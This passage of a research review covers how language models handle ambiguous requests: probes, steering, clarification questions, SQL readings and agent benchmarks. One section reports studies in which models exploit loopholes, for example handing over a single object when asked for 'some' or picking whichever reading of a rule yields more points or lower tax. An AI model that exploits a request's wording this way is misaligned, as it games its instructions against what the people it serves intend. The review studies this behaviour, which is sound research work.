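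### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider what information a particular model has. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only one of the films has only one answer available.

They define W as the set of answers that are correct under at least one reading of the question, and M as the set of answers in W that the model can give. A question is ambiguous in the world if W has more than one answer, and ambiguous for the model if M does. For a model that knows only the 2016 film, W has two answers and M has one.

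To find M, Tang and colleagues asked the model the dataset's specific questions, such as one that names the 1967 film, ten times each. An answer went into M if the model gave it at least nine times. On AmbigQA, larger and more capable models had more answers in M on average, and the size of M tracked the size of W more closely. But even the strongest model fell well short of the full set.

This shows that larger models can give more of the possible answers when specific questions have already resolved the ambiguity. To test whether models also give those answers when they see the original question, Tang and colleagues asked them once to list every plausible answer. The table shows how often the list matched M exactly, on the cleaned questions and on 100 clear ones.

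| | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 84% |

GPT-5.5 rarely invented alternatives for clear questions. For ambiguous ones, it listed on average 69% of the answers it could give when asked about each reading specifically, so it missed some readings that it knew enough to answer.

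Database requests were harder. On 96 requests from *AMBROSIA* (2024), a test in which each reading calls for a different database query, GPT-5.5's list matched M 11% of the time. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) measured how often a model covered every reading of a request. GPT-5.4 did so 8.4% of the time at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high effort, while a model the researchers trained for the task reached 74.1%. They concluded that targeted training matters more for this task than model size or extra reasoning.

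Tang and colleagues also propose CircleClar, a way to estimate M without a list of correct answers. The model lists possible answers several times, then writes a specific question for each one and answers that question ten times. CircleClar keeps an answer if the model gives it again at least six times. For example, it keeps "Sterling Holloway" if the model writes a question about the 1967 film for that answer and then usually answers the question with "Sterling Holloway". This removed many bad candidates from the smaller models' lists but helped the larger models less. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

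Defining ambiguity by M has a practical drawback. Tang and colleagues' rule is that the model should answer if M has only one member, so a user who meant the 2016 film would be told "Sterling Holloway", with no sign that the question could mean anything else. The question is equally unclear whichever model receives it. A model that knows there are two films, but not who voiced the snake in the second, could still ask which one the user means. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer.

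They also count readings that lead to the same answer as one reading. That makes sense for factual questions, where the user gets the right answer either way. But *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for measuring ambiguity from the interpretations instead of the answers they produce.

### Perceived ambiguity

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, had already described ambiguity as dependent on a model's knowledge. They called this perceived ambiguity. To measure it with a single number, they had the model rewrite a question to make it more specific, then compared how uncertain the model was about the words of each version. For example, the model rewrote "How many pages in a brave new world?" to ask about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book.

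The uncertainty at each word is its entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all the words that the model considers possible at that point and p is the probability of each. Entropy is high when many words seem about equally likely and zero when the model is certain. If H is the average entropy over a whole question, then:

information gain = H(original question) − H(rewritten question)

A large gain counts as a sign that the model treated the original as ambiguous and had the information to fill in what was missing. If the model has information about only one edition, it can add little, and the gain should be small.

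However, the gain can also rise for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Suppose a question has eight words with an average entropy of 3, and the model adds eight predictable words with an average entropy of 1. The overall average falls to 2, a gain of 1, even if the new words don't rule out any reading. "By Aldous Huxley" is such an addition, because it is easy to predict after the title and doesn't specify which edition the user means.

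Kim and colleagues used the measure to choose examples for training Llama 2 and Mistral models to ask for clarification, and the results suggest that it is useful for this. They tested Llama 2 7B on detecting questions that left out a place, using a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The model scored 35.0 after training on the labelled ambiguous questions with the lowest gain, 39.3 after training on randomly chosen ambiguous questions, and 41.0 after training on those with the highest gain. Choosing questions by gain alone, including ones labelled clear in the dataset, gave 43.1.

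Unlike information gain, which doesn't identify the readings, CircleClar produces a list of answers. Tang and colleagues tested how well CircleClar and several earlier methods, including a modified version of information gain, predicted whether M contained at least two answers. CircleClar did best overall, and most of the others were close to chance. But the comparison may favour CircleClar because the researchers used the same kind of repeated answering to decide which answers belonged in M.

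## How several readings are represented inside a model

A model can work out more about an ambiguity than its output includes, as GPT-5.5's incomplete lists of answers showed. Researchers have therefore examined models' activations and given models a reason to prefer one reading over another.

"The man saw the woman with the telescope" can mean that the man looked through the telescope or that the woman had it. A model might carry a signal that the sentence is ambiguous without representing either reading. It might represent both readings, with separate information about who has the telescope in each. It might also use the signal or the readings when it generates text. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

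To show that a model registers ambiguity, researchers have to find activations that differ between ambiguous and clear inputs that are otherwise matched, for example in length. To show that it represents separate readings, they have to recover each one by itself. To show that it uses those readings, they have to change the relevant activations and see the output change as predicted, or find behaviour that the model couldn't produce with only one reading. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the grammatical information a model contains and the information it uses. A successful probe shows that activations contain information about, say, whether a subject is singular. If removing that information makes the model worse at choosing verbs, the model was using it.

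### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token. In Mistral 7B, for example, there are 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes one such list, or an average over several tokens, and calculates

p = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the input is ambiguous. For example, with two activations, 1.5 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the total is 2 and the probability is about 0.88.

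Researchers fit the probe's weights to a set of labelled inputs, then test it on new ones, leaving the model unchanged. They keep the probe simple so that its success reflects information in the activations rather than computation by the probe. But a probe will use any difference between the ambiguous and clear questions. If the clear questions are longer, a probe that detects length will appear to detect ambiguity.

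### One neuron for ambiguity?

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* used questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on a time or place. The researchers paired each ambiguous question with a more specific version. They trained probes on 400 questions of each kind and tested them on 1,000 of each, averaging the layer 14 activations over all tokens.

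They then looked for the positions in the list, which they call neurons, that mattered most to the probe. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, added random noise to the top few and measured how far the probe's accuracy fell. This identified one neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results on AmbigQA, including the effects of steering the models.

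| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, all neurons | 93.3% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Detection, selected neurons only | 90.3% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Stopped answering, selected neurons steered | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| Stopped answering, all neurons steered | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |

When the researchers prompted the same models instead, accuracy was between 48% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The same neurons ranked highest for both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset worked well on the other. On 1,000 questions from a trivia dataset, most of them unambiguous, the probes for the selected neurons were right 89% to 98.5% of the time.

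These results show that the activations separate the two sets of questions, but the sets differ in more than ambiguity. The clear questions are usually ambiguous ones with details added, which makes them longer as well as clearer. For instance, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes a question about the NBA All-Star game.

The Mistral neuron's position is a reason to suspect that it tracks length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few positions in many models hold very large values, often thousands of times the typical size, at the first token and sometimes at others such as full stops. These values hardly vary with the input. In the first version of Mistral 7B they occur at position 2070, which is also the position of the single "ambiguity neuron" in the later version. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined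 Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found such values in that later version and in Gemma 7B too. Replacing them with their averages barely affected how well the models predicted text.

When researchers average a neuron's values over all tokens, a constant value at one token can reveal the length of the question. Suppose a neuron has a value of 300 at the first token and about zero at the rest. Its average is 30 over a ten-token question and 20 over a fifteen-token one, so a probe could separate the two by length alone. This explanation rests on the matching position, and neither research team tested it, but it would fit two other findings. Both datasets pair shorter questions with more detailed ones, which could be why the same neurons worked for both. The selected neuron in Gemma also gave over 90% accuracy at layer 2, which is very early for a model to have detected that a question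 has several answers. A simple check would be to give a classifier only the number of tokens.

### What steering changed

For the steering experiment, the researchers derived a direction by comparing 100 ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer with 100 clear ones. They then shifted the activations for 500 other ambiguous questions that the model had originally answered directly. Steering three neurons in Llama stopped it from answering about half of these questions.

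The neurons affect whether these models answer, and the effect depends on the direction of steering, which random disturbance would not explain. When the models had already declined to answer, the steering that stopped them from answering other questions left the refusal in place at least 92% of the time. Steering the other way made them answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had declined.

It is less clear that they do so by signalling ambiguity. The researchers counted both requests for clarification and refusals for lack of information as successes. After steering, Gemma stopped naming the current prime minister of Iraq and said that it had no access to real-time information, which isn't a response to a second reading. The direction was also derived by comparing questions the model had declined to answer with questions it had answered, so it may largely represent declining. Steering the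 model on clear questions would have helped to settle this, because a signal of ambiguity should make it ask what the user means, while a general tendency to refuse would make it decline for other reasons. The researchers tested whether their probe mistook clear questions for ambiguous ones, but not how steering changed the model's responses to clear questions.

In an example from Nikas and colleagues, steering changed whether a model called a phrase ambiguous. The prompt asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and invited the model to mention anything ambiguous. When the researchers added an "ambiguity vector" to the model's activations, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title. When they subtracted the vector, it wrote that the person's identity was not ambiguous. This is closer to the desired effect, but with the vector added, the model reported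 an ambiguity that the word "current" had already removed.

A model's activations can also distinguish kinds of response without showing that the model has detected anything in the input. *AmbiSteer* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and compared responses that acknowledge an ambiguity with ones that adopt a single interpretation. A direction in the activations separated the two kinds 99.2% to 100% of the time in the layers that the researchers steered. Because the model responded by choosing option A or B, the researchers checked whether the same direction also separated the letters, and it did no better than chance. This rules out the letters as an explanation, but the result is still about the model's response, not the ambiguity of the question or image.

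### Signals that models don't report

Karamolegkou and colleagues probed Llama-3 and Gemma with inputs that were much better matched for length: 142 variants of the telescope sentence, most with one word changed. When prompted, the models had labelled such sentences poorly, but probes on the activations at the last noun or the final punctuation mark reached an accuracy of 0.9 or more from layer 5 onwards. Probes at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, reached 0.85 to 0.90 from layer 12.

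Accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 at the first noun and the verb. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "saw" can't reflect whether the sentence will end in "telescope" or "book". Those scores must have come from earlier words or from the balance of the sample, so they are probably a better baseline for the later tokens than 0.5.

The last noun almost determines the label, so a probe could succeed just by detecting whether that noun names something people see with. To rule this out, researchers could train the probe on the telescope sentences and test it on "The girl hit the boy with the book", where "book" creates an ambiguity instead of removing one. If the probe still worked, it would be detecting something more general than a category of nouns.

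Karamolegkou and colleagues found no single direction that coded for ambiguity. When they plotted the activations, ambiguous and clear variants formed clusters, but some of both kinds gathered around the original sentence. They suspect memorisation, because many of their source sentences are widely available online. The results still show that information useful for the task was present when the models gave wrong answers, though perhaps not in a form they could use.

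In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous questions about company accounts. For example, the answer to "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" is $46.75 billion for the whole company in 2023, but $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division. In four open Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, they compared the activations for each question alone with those for the question plus a clarifying context. The difference was small through most layers and peaked in the last few.

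They also trained probes on the two larger models to distinguish two kinds of ambiguity: which part of a company the user means, as in the Meta question, and which accounting measure. The probes were right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common kind. This task is harder than detecting an added context, and the result suggests that the activations contain information about the source of the ambiguity. But the questions' vocabulary may be enough to predict the source. For instance, questions that mention a growth rate might more often be ambiguous about the measure.

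Wang and colleagues caution that their probes show what information is available, not whether the model uses it. They also point out that a question with added context is longer and contains different words, so the first comparison may partly detect extra text. They call for controls with neutral context of the same length, a classifier given only the words, and steering experiments.

Some of their questions are ambiguous about when a company counts revenue as earned. None of the models in their main evaluation asked about this, but probes detected it more easily than the other two kinds of ambiguity in the activations of the open models, scoring 0.93 against about 0.77 (guessing scores 0.5). The benchmark has only nine such questions, and most seem to involve the timing of revenue, so a probe might do well just by recognising the topic. A training experiment gives stronger evidence that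 a model's behaviour can diverge from what probes detect. The researchers trained a small model to ask about the right kind of ambiguity. It then asked much more often, but the probes detected the kind of ambiguity no better than before, so the training had apparently changed the model's behaviour without changing what its activations contained.

### Looking for the readings themselves

None of these probes recovers the separate readings. A probe can correctly label the telescope sentence ambiguous without showing whether the model represents the reading in which the woman has the telescope. The best evidence on readings comes from models' outputs.

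One way to test whether a model represents several readings is to use sentences with scope ambiguity. "Every woman squeezed a man" can be about one man or several, so researchers can present each interpretation separately in a multiple-choice test and check whether the model accepts both. In 2024, Gaurav Kamath and colleagues used a multiple-choice approach with about 1,000 scope-ambiguous sentences. According to Karamolegkou and colleagues, the results suggested that models may be sensitive to the ambiguity.

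In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a more demanding readout, in which models had to produce the readings themselves by translating ambiguous sentences into logical formulas. Each formula has only one reading, so "A and B or C" has to become either "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". If A and B are false and C is true, the first formula is true and the second is false. Models could recover more than one formula for sentences like this, which shows that they can express both readings. A yes/no label could not show this.

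A model may produce two readings without holding both at once. It could settle on one reading each time and vary between attempts, or work out the second only after writing down the first. For the same reason, a model may not hold both readings even if it can compute each reading of a database request when asked for it alone, or if its answers change as researchers let it keep more of a reasoning trace. The continuation test in AmbiEnt comes closer to showing that a model holds both, but it may be too easy to be conclusive.

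Probes could test for simultaneous readings more directly. Researchers could train one probe on unambiguous sentences in which the man uses an instrument and another on unambiguous sentences in which the woman has an object. If the model holds both readings of the telescope sentence, both probes should respond to it. Weakening the activations for one reading should then make the model more likely to give the other when asked who had the telescope. The probing studies described here didn't attempt this.

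### Choosing a reading for advantage

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models would use a second reading if it served a goal. They gave 14 models a stock of objects, such as gold rings or pencils, and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Giving one object technically complies, though someone who asks for "some gold rings" almost certainly wants more than one. (This differs from the usual scalar implicature of "some", which is "not all".)

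In a separate multiple-choice question, 11 of the 14 models, including all the large ones, always answered that the user wanted more than one object. Yet Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Neither became more generous when it had 10,000 objects instead of ten, or when the objects were cheap, although a person would have less reason to withhold paper clips than sports cars.

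The contrast between the two answers rules out a simple misunderstanding of "some". But the question about intent came in a separate prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model considered both readings when deciding what to give. It could have looked for the smallest number that would count as complying. In one published response, Llama wrote that "some" was ambiguous and chose the smallest possible quantity, although Choi and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

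Their experiment with "and" and "or" gives stronger evidence, because it requires a model to switch readings. In one version, a card game has the rule that a player earns 10 points if a card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The player's card is heart-shaped and black, with an H. The researchers then reversed the payoffs:

| Rule | "(diamond and white) or H" (true) | "diamond and (white or H)" (false) |
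|---|---|---|
| 10 points if true, 90 otherwise | 10 | 90 |
| 90 points if true, 10 otherwise | 90 | 10 |

We can't tell from one game why a model claimed 90 points, because it may group the words that way whatever the payoffs are. If a second game reverses the payoffs, a model that always groups the words the same way gets 90 points in one game and 10 in the other. Choi and colleagues rescaled the results so that the lower payoff counts as 0 and the higher as 100. A model that has a fixed reading or chooses at random therefore averages 50, while a model that always picks the reading to its advantage averages 100.

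A model could also score high by ignoring the rule and claiming the larger payoff. The researchers checked for this with cards on which both readings give the lower payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the rule on 93% of these cards and GPT-4o on 99.7%. If Claude had ignored the rule on 7% of all cards and kept to one reading on the rest, it would have averaged 53.5, so an average slightly above 50 would not show that it had switched between readings.

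Of the three closed models, Claude exploited the ambiguity most, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but even Claude scored far below 100. Larger Qwen2.5 models tended to exploit it more than smaller ones. The models also correctly answered that an opponent would want them to have fewer points, but that answer concerns what opponents want, not which reading the rule's author intended.

The researchers ran the same test with tax rules, where the model had to minimise a client's bill. The larger models and the closed ones again tended to choose the reading that favoured the client. But many models answered that the government would prefer the client to pay less. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expected answer, that the government would want more tax, only 4% of the time, and some outputs included the argument that high rates can reduce revenue. So it isn't clear that these models treated the favourable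 reading as going against anyone's wishes. The reversal still tests whether they switched readings, because a model that follows the rule can get the lower rate in both versions only by grouping the words differently.

Several models did not exploit the loopholes. Claude and the Qwen2.5 models gave away more than one object when asked for "some", although Claude and Qwen2.5-72B switched readings in the tests with "and" and "or". The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which generate long reasoning, generally exploited neither kind of ambiguity. The smallest of them appeared to do so on the tax rules, but mostly because it picked the lower number regardless of the rule. The 32-billion-parameter version understood what the user wanted and followed the clear rules of the card game 98% of the time, so it wasn't simply confused. It may never have found the second reading, or it may have found it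 and not used it, so only successful exploitation is evidence of what a model can represent.

In a published example from the card game, Claude first applied the rule in the ordinary way and got 10 points. It then noted that the task was to get the maximum, looked for another valid interpretation, and claimed 90. If that text reflects how Claude reached its answer, it found the second reading because it had a reason to look for one, and it didn't need to hold both readings when it first processed the rule.

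## Reporting, asking or guessing when a request is ambiguous

In the card game, Claude had a reason to look for a second reading. With an ordinary request, the second reading may be the one the user meant, and a model that finds it still has to decide how to respond.

### Ways to respond and what they cost

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks for the "average rental price per day" of some films. Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the films' daily prices gives ($3 + $1)/2, or $2.00 a day. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $6/4, or $1.50.

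The model could answer "$2.00". This is the quickest response if it's what the analyst meant, but if it isn't, the analyst may never find out, because $2.00 looks as plausible as $1.50. The model could also state its guess by adding that it averaged each film's daily price. The analyst then has a little more to read but can object. Giving both figures saves the analyst from having to object, but it becomes unwieldy when there are many readings. It also rarely works for actions, since an assistant can't both delete a file and keep it. Asking which average the analyst wants makes a wrong answer less likely, but the analyst has to reply and wait, even if the guess would have been fine.

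In the block-building game, asking was worthwhile only if the natural inference was less than 75% likely to be right. That threshold is higher when a wrong guess does more damage. If answering a question takes the user one minute and a wrong guess wastes ten, the threshold is 90%, and it rises to 99.8% if a wrong guess deletes files that take 500 minutes to restore. A question is useful only if the reply could change what the model does. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) builds the trade-off between asking and guessing into a task where a model has to identify an object and loses 0.1 points for every question it asks about it.

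### Recognising an ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie compared how models label ambiguous questions with how they answer them. Eight of the ten models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, but they also labelled 41% to 68% of the clear ones ambiguous. The researchers also had the models answer the questions and used GPT-5-nano to classify the replies. The table shows results for the 575 ambiguous questions.

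| | Labelled ambiguous | Asked a clarifying question | Asked when given Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it also did so for 5.4% of the clear questions, so it wasn't picking out the ambiguous ones. Giving the models retrieved passages made most of them ask even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer.

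The title *Knowing but Not Showing* overstates these results. With so many false alarms, the labels are weak evidence that the models recognized ambiguity. The classification also had no category for replies that state an assumption or cover several readings, so a reply listing every actress who played Annie would have counted as a direct answer. The study therefore shows that these models rarely asked for clarification, but not how often their replies hid an ambiguity.

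The classifier also made mistakes. It labelled GPT-4.1 as answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on 0.3% and refusing none, so at least 99.2% of the replies should have been classed as answers without a question or refusal. It put only 91.7% in that category, and this gap of at least 7.5 percentage points is larger than any of the asking rates.

Listing every reading would often have failed anyway, because each ambiguous question had about four specific versions and even the best model answered all of them correctly for only 22% of the questions. Tang and colleagues accounted for such gaps in knowledge by asking about each reading separately.

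### Readings that models can compute but don't report

Xu and colleagues also checked each reading separately in SpecBridge, a test built from database requests. The model translates a request into SQL, a database query language, and the researchers run the query to check the result. For each test they wrote three requests that differ in a single phrase. In the film example, one asks for the average of each film's daily price, another asks for the average price divided by the average duration, and the third, the open request, asks only for the average rental price per day. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one figure for the open request, it left out the other figure even though it was able to compute it.

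The requests concern 12 databases from existing benchmarks. To find realistic ambiguities, the researchers looked at benchmark questions that models got wrong only because of the wording. Two of the researchers then reviewed 307 sets of requests without seeing any model's answers and kept 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. The results cover only the 204 sets with kinds of ambiguity that benchmark authors resolve in different ways.

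The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They were prompted to state any important assumption that the request left open, and to write a query for any other reading the request supported. All four responded to the open film request by averaging the daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also gave the other result. In the real database, G has the highest daily price on one reading ($0.668) and the lowest on the other ($0.597) among the three film ratings for which the paper gives both results.

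Across all the sets, the models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. But in the sets where they could compute both readings, they often gave only one for the open request:

| | Gave both readings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

When a model missed a reading, it could compute that reading on request in 72% to 94% of cases. The models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of all sets, so some users would have learned of the choice without getting the second figure. When the wording had settled the choice, each model raised it in at most one of 204 responses, whereas false alarms were frequent in Su and Cardie's labelling task. This suggests that these models could report more ambiguities before false alarms began to bother users.

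Xu and colleagues call most of the misses failures to report, but a model that can compute a reading on request may not have thought of it when it answered the open request. The results for ties support this explanation. When several rows tie for first place, a query can return one or all of them, but a request for "the highest" doesn't draw attention to the choice. Sonnet gave both readings in only one of 22 such sets, compared with 68% of the sets about how to average. Sampling more answers didn't help much. On 55 sets, five queries from the same model included both readings in at most 14, whereas a single response from Sonnet with an explanation included both in 34.

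### Why single-answer benchmarks miss this

BIRD and Spider, two widely used collections of database questions, compare a model's result with one reference result. A model that happens to guess the benchmark authors' reading gets full marks, and a model that also reports the other reading gets nothing extra. These are three of the BIRD questions that have a second reading:

| Question | BIRD's answer | Other reading |
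|---|---|---|
| Who is the tallest superhero? | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
| How many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with bank AB? | 2,260 (every matching row) | 55 (each account once) |
| How many patients diagnosed with SJS have a normal protein level? | 780 (lab records) | 37 (patients) |

The answer depends on how the question is read in 156 of BIRD's development questions, about a tenth of the total. Xu and colleagues confirmed that both readings were valid for 79 of these questions and tested the four models on them. Accuracy was 25% when scored against BIRD's answers and 57% when either reading counted as correct. That gain overstates the real ambiguity, because some of BIRD's answers look wrong. For example, BIRD counts lab records when asked how many patients have a normal protein level, but the person asking would probably want the number of patients.

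The expected reading also depends on who wrote the question. For open questions about an extreme value, BIRD and Spider return a single row over 90% of the time, but two older datasets included in Spider do so for only 21 of 247 questions. A model could therefore give the same kind of answer to the same wording and be right in one dataset and wrong in another.

### Deciding first whether a choice is open

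Xu and colleagues also tested a method called Decide-then-answer. The model first lists the readings of the request, writing each as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it. Otherwise it answers up to four, each in a separate call, and the user sees the first result with the others as alternatives. The table compares this method with a single call with a simpler prompt, on 111 of the sets. Precision is the share of the model's queries that gave the correct result for a specific request, so unnecessary alternatives lower it.

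| | Open requests with both readings | Precision on specific requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, single call | 64 of 111 | 95% |
| Sonnet 5.5, Decide-then-answer | 78 of 111 | 96% |
| GPT-6 Sol, single call | 47 of 111 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Decide-then-answer | 62 of 111 | 94% |

The paper's headline gain of 63 percentage points is relative to a system that returns only one answer and so can never give both readings. Compared with the single call, the gain is 13 points. On AMBROSIA, which has other kinds of ambiguity, the gain is 14 points, but the method covered every reading for only 36% to 41% of the ambiguous questions.

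Giving the alternatives also took fewer user turns than asking. A simulated user had one reading in mind and stated it if the first reply didn't cover it. On AMBROSIA questions, Decide-then-answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked whenever it detected ambiguity. Only 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, so at least 15 of the saved turns must have been replies to questions about clear requests. False alarms therefore add far fewer user turns when the model answers than when it asks. But the simulated user always recognised the right reading, and the count excludes the time a real person would spend comparing alternatives.

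Once the user has picked a reading, the model still has to apply it correctly. Adding the choice to the original request as an extra clause gave the right result 81% of the time. Two methods that had the model rewrite the request scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower, mostly because the rewrites lost other details.

### Training models to list readings

Developers can also train a model to give several interpretations of a request in one response. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata trained Qwen3-4B to produce up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

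They used reinforcement learning with a different reward for each kind of request:

- For an ambiguous request, the reward is recall, the share of the correct answers that the model listed.
- For a clear request, the reward is precision, the share of the listed answers that are correct.

Suppose an ambiguous request has two correct answers, and the model lists both along with an incorrect one. Its recall is 2/2, so it gets the full reward. If it lists three answers to a clear request and one is correct, it gets 1/3. The method needs examples labeled with all their correct answers, but it doesn't need written interpretations, which are harder to collect.

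The model covered every reading of 4% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous requests before reinforcement training and 74% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 59% but carried over poorly to AmbiQT, a different set of database questions, where the fine-tuned model covered every reading 9% of the time and the reinforcement-trained model 49%. A prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reached 38%. Human judges found that about nine in ten of the reinforcement-trained model's interpretations matched the answers it gave with them.

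The trained model did worse on questions about a passage of text, where it listed too many answers. It found the correct answer to 91% of the clear questions, but only 41% of the answers it listed were correct, which suggests that it typically gave about two answers when one would do. With fine-tuning, 71% of the answers listed for clear questions were correct, but the model covered every reading of only 20% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that listing extra readings is safer than guessing wrong without mentioning the ambiguity. That may be true for a risky request, but most requests are clear, and a user who always gets two answers might soon stop reading the second. The training data had three ambiguous examples for every clear one, which probably encouraged the model to list extra answers.

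### Training models when to ask

A model that asks questions has to learn both when to ask and what to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on both skills with a method called CIGAsk. During training, GPT-4o simulated a user who knew the intended question.

For each question the model asks, it earns a reward based on how much the reply helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

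gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A question that only makes the user repeat the request gains nothing. In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, got the same request again and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

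A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear request. The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer.

| | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
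| Untrained, always answers | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, chooses for itself | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking gave the worst score, but the model was untrained and used a fixed question template, so the result is stronger evidence against bad questions than against asking. Much of CIGAsk's improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training on the task, and the two rewards for asking account for the last 0.11 points.

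CIGAsk has a false alarm rate of 26%, and only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so about 60% of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. For every 100 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The simulated user answered even the unnecessary questions. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the simulated user has to say that it doesn't know if the model asks about a detail that the user's intended question doesn't specify. For example, someone who wants the release date of the first Harry Potter book may have no particular country in mind, so asking "In which country?" would waste a turn.

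### Agents with incomplete instructions

A wrong guess can do more harm when the model carries out a task than when it answers a question. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as summarising sales records and setting file permissions, into seven versions each. One version was fully specified, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it completed the intended task and kept to all its constraints.

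| | Completed | Kept to constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Constraints missing | 78% | 5% | 0% |

Unclear goals mainly stopped agents from completing the task. Unclear context did too, and made them use about 60% more text, perhaps because they had to search for the right source. When constraints were unclear, agents usually completed the task but broke a rule.

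Nobody had told the agents in the last row the rules, so the 0% doesn't show that they ignored them. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles or a "validation packet" containing credentials. The version with missing constraints drops this rule, no longer mentions credentials when describing the packet, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, but the scoring still counts a violation. The result shows that these agents depended completely on the stated rule, and a human assistant with the same instructions might well have done the same.

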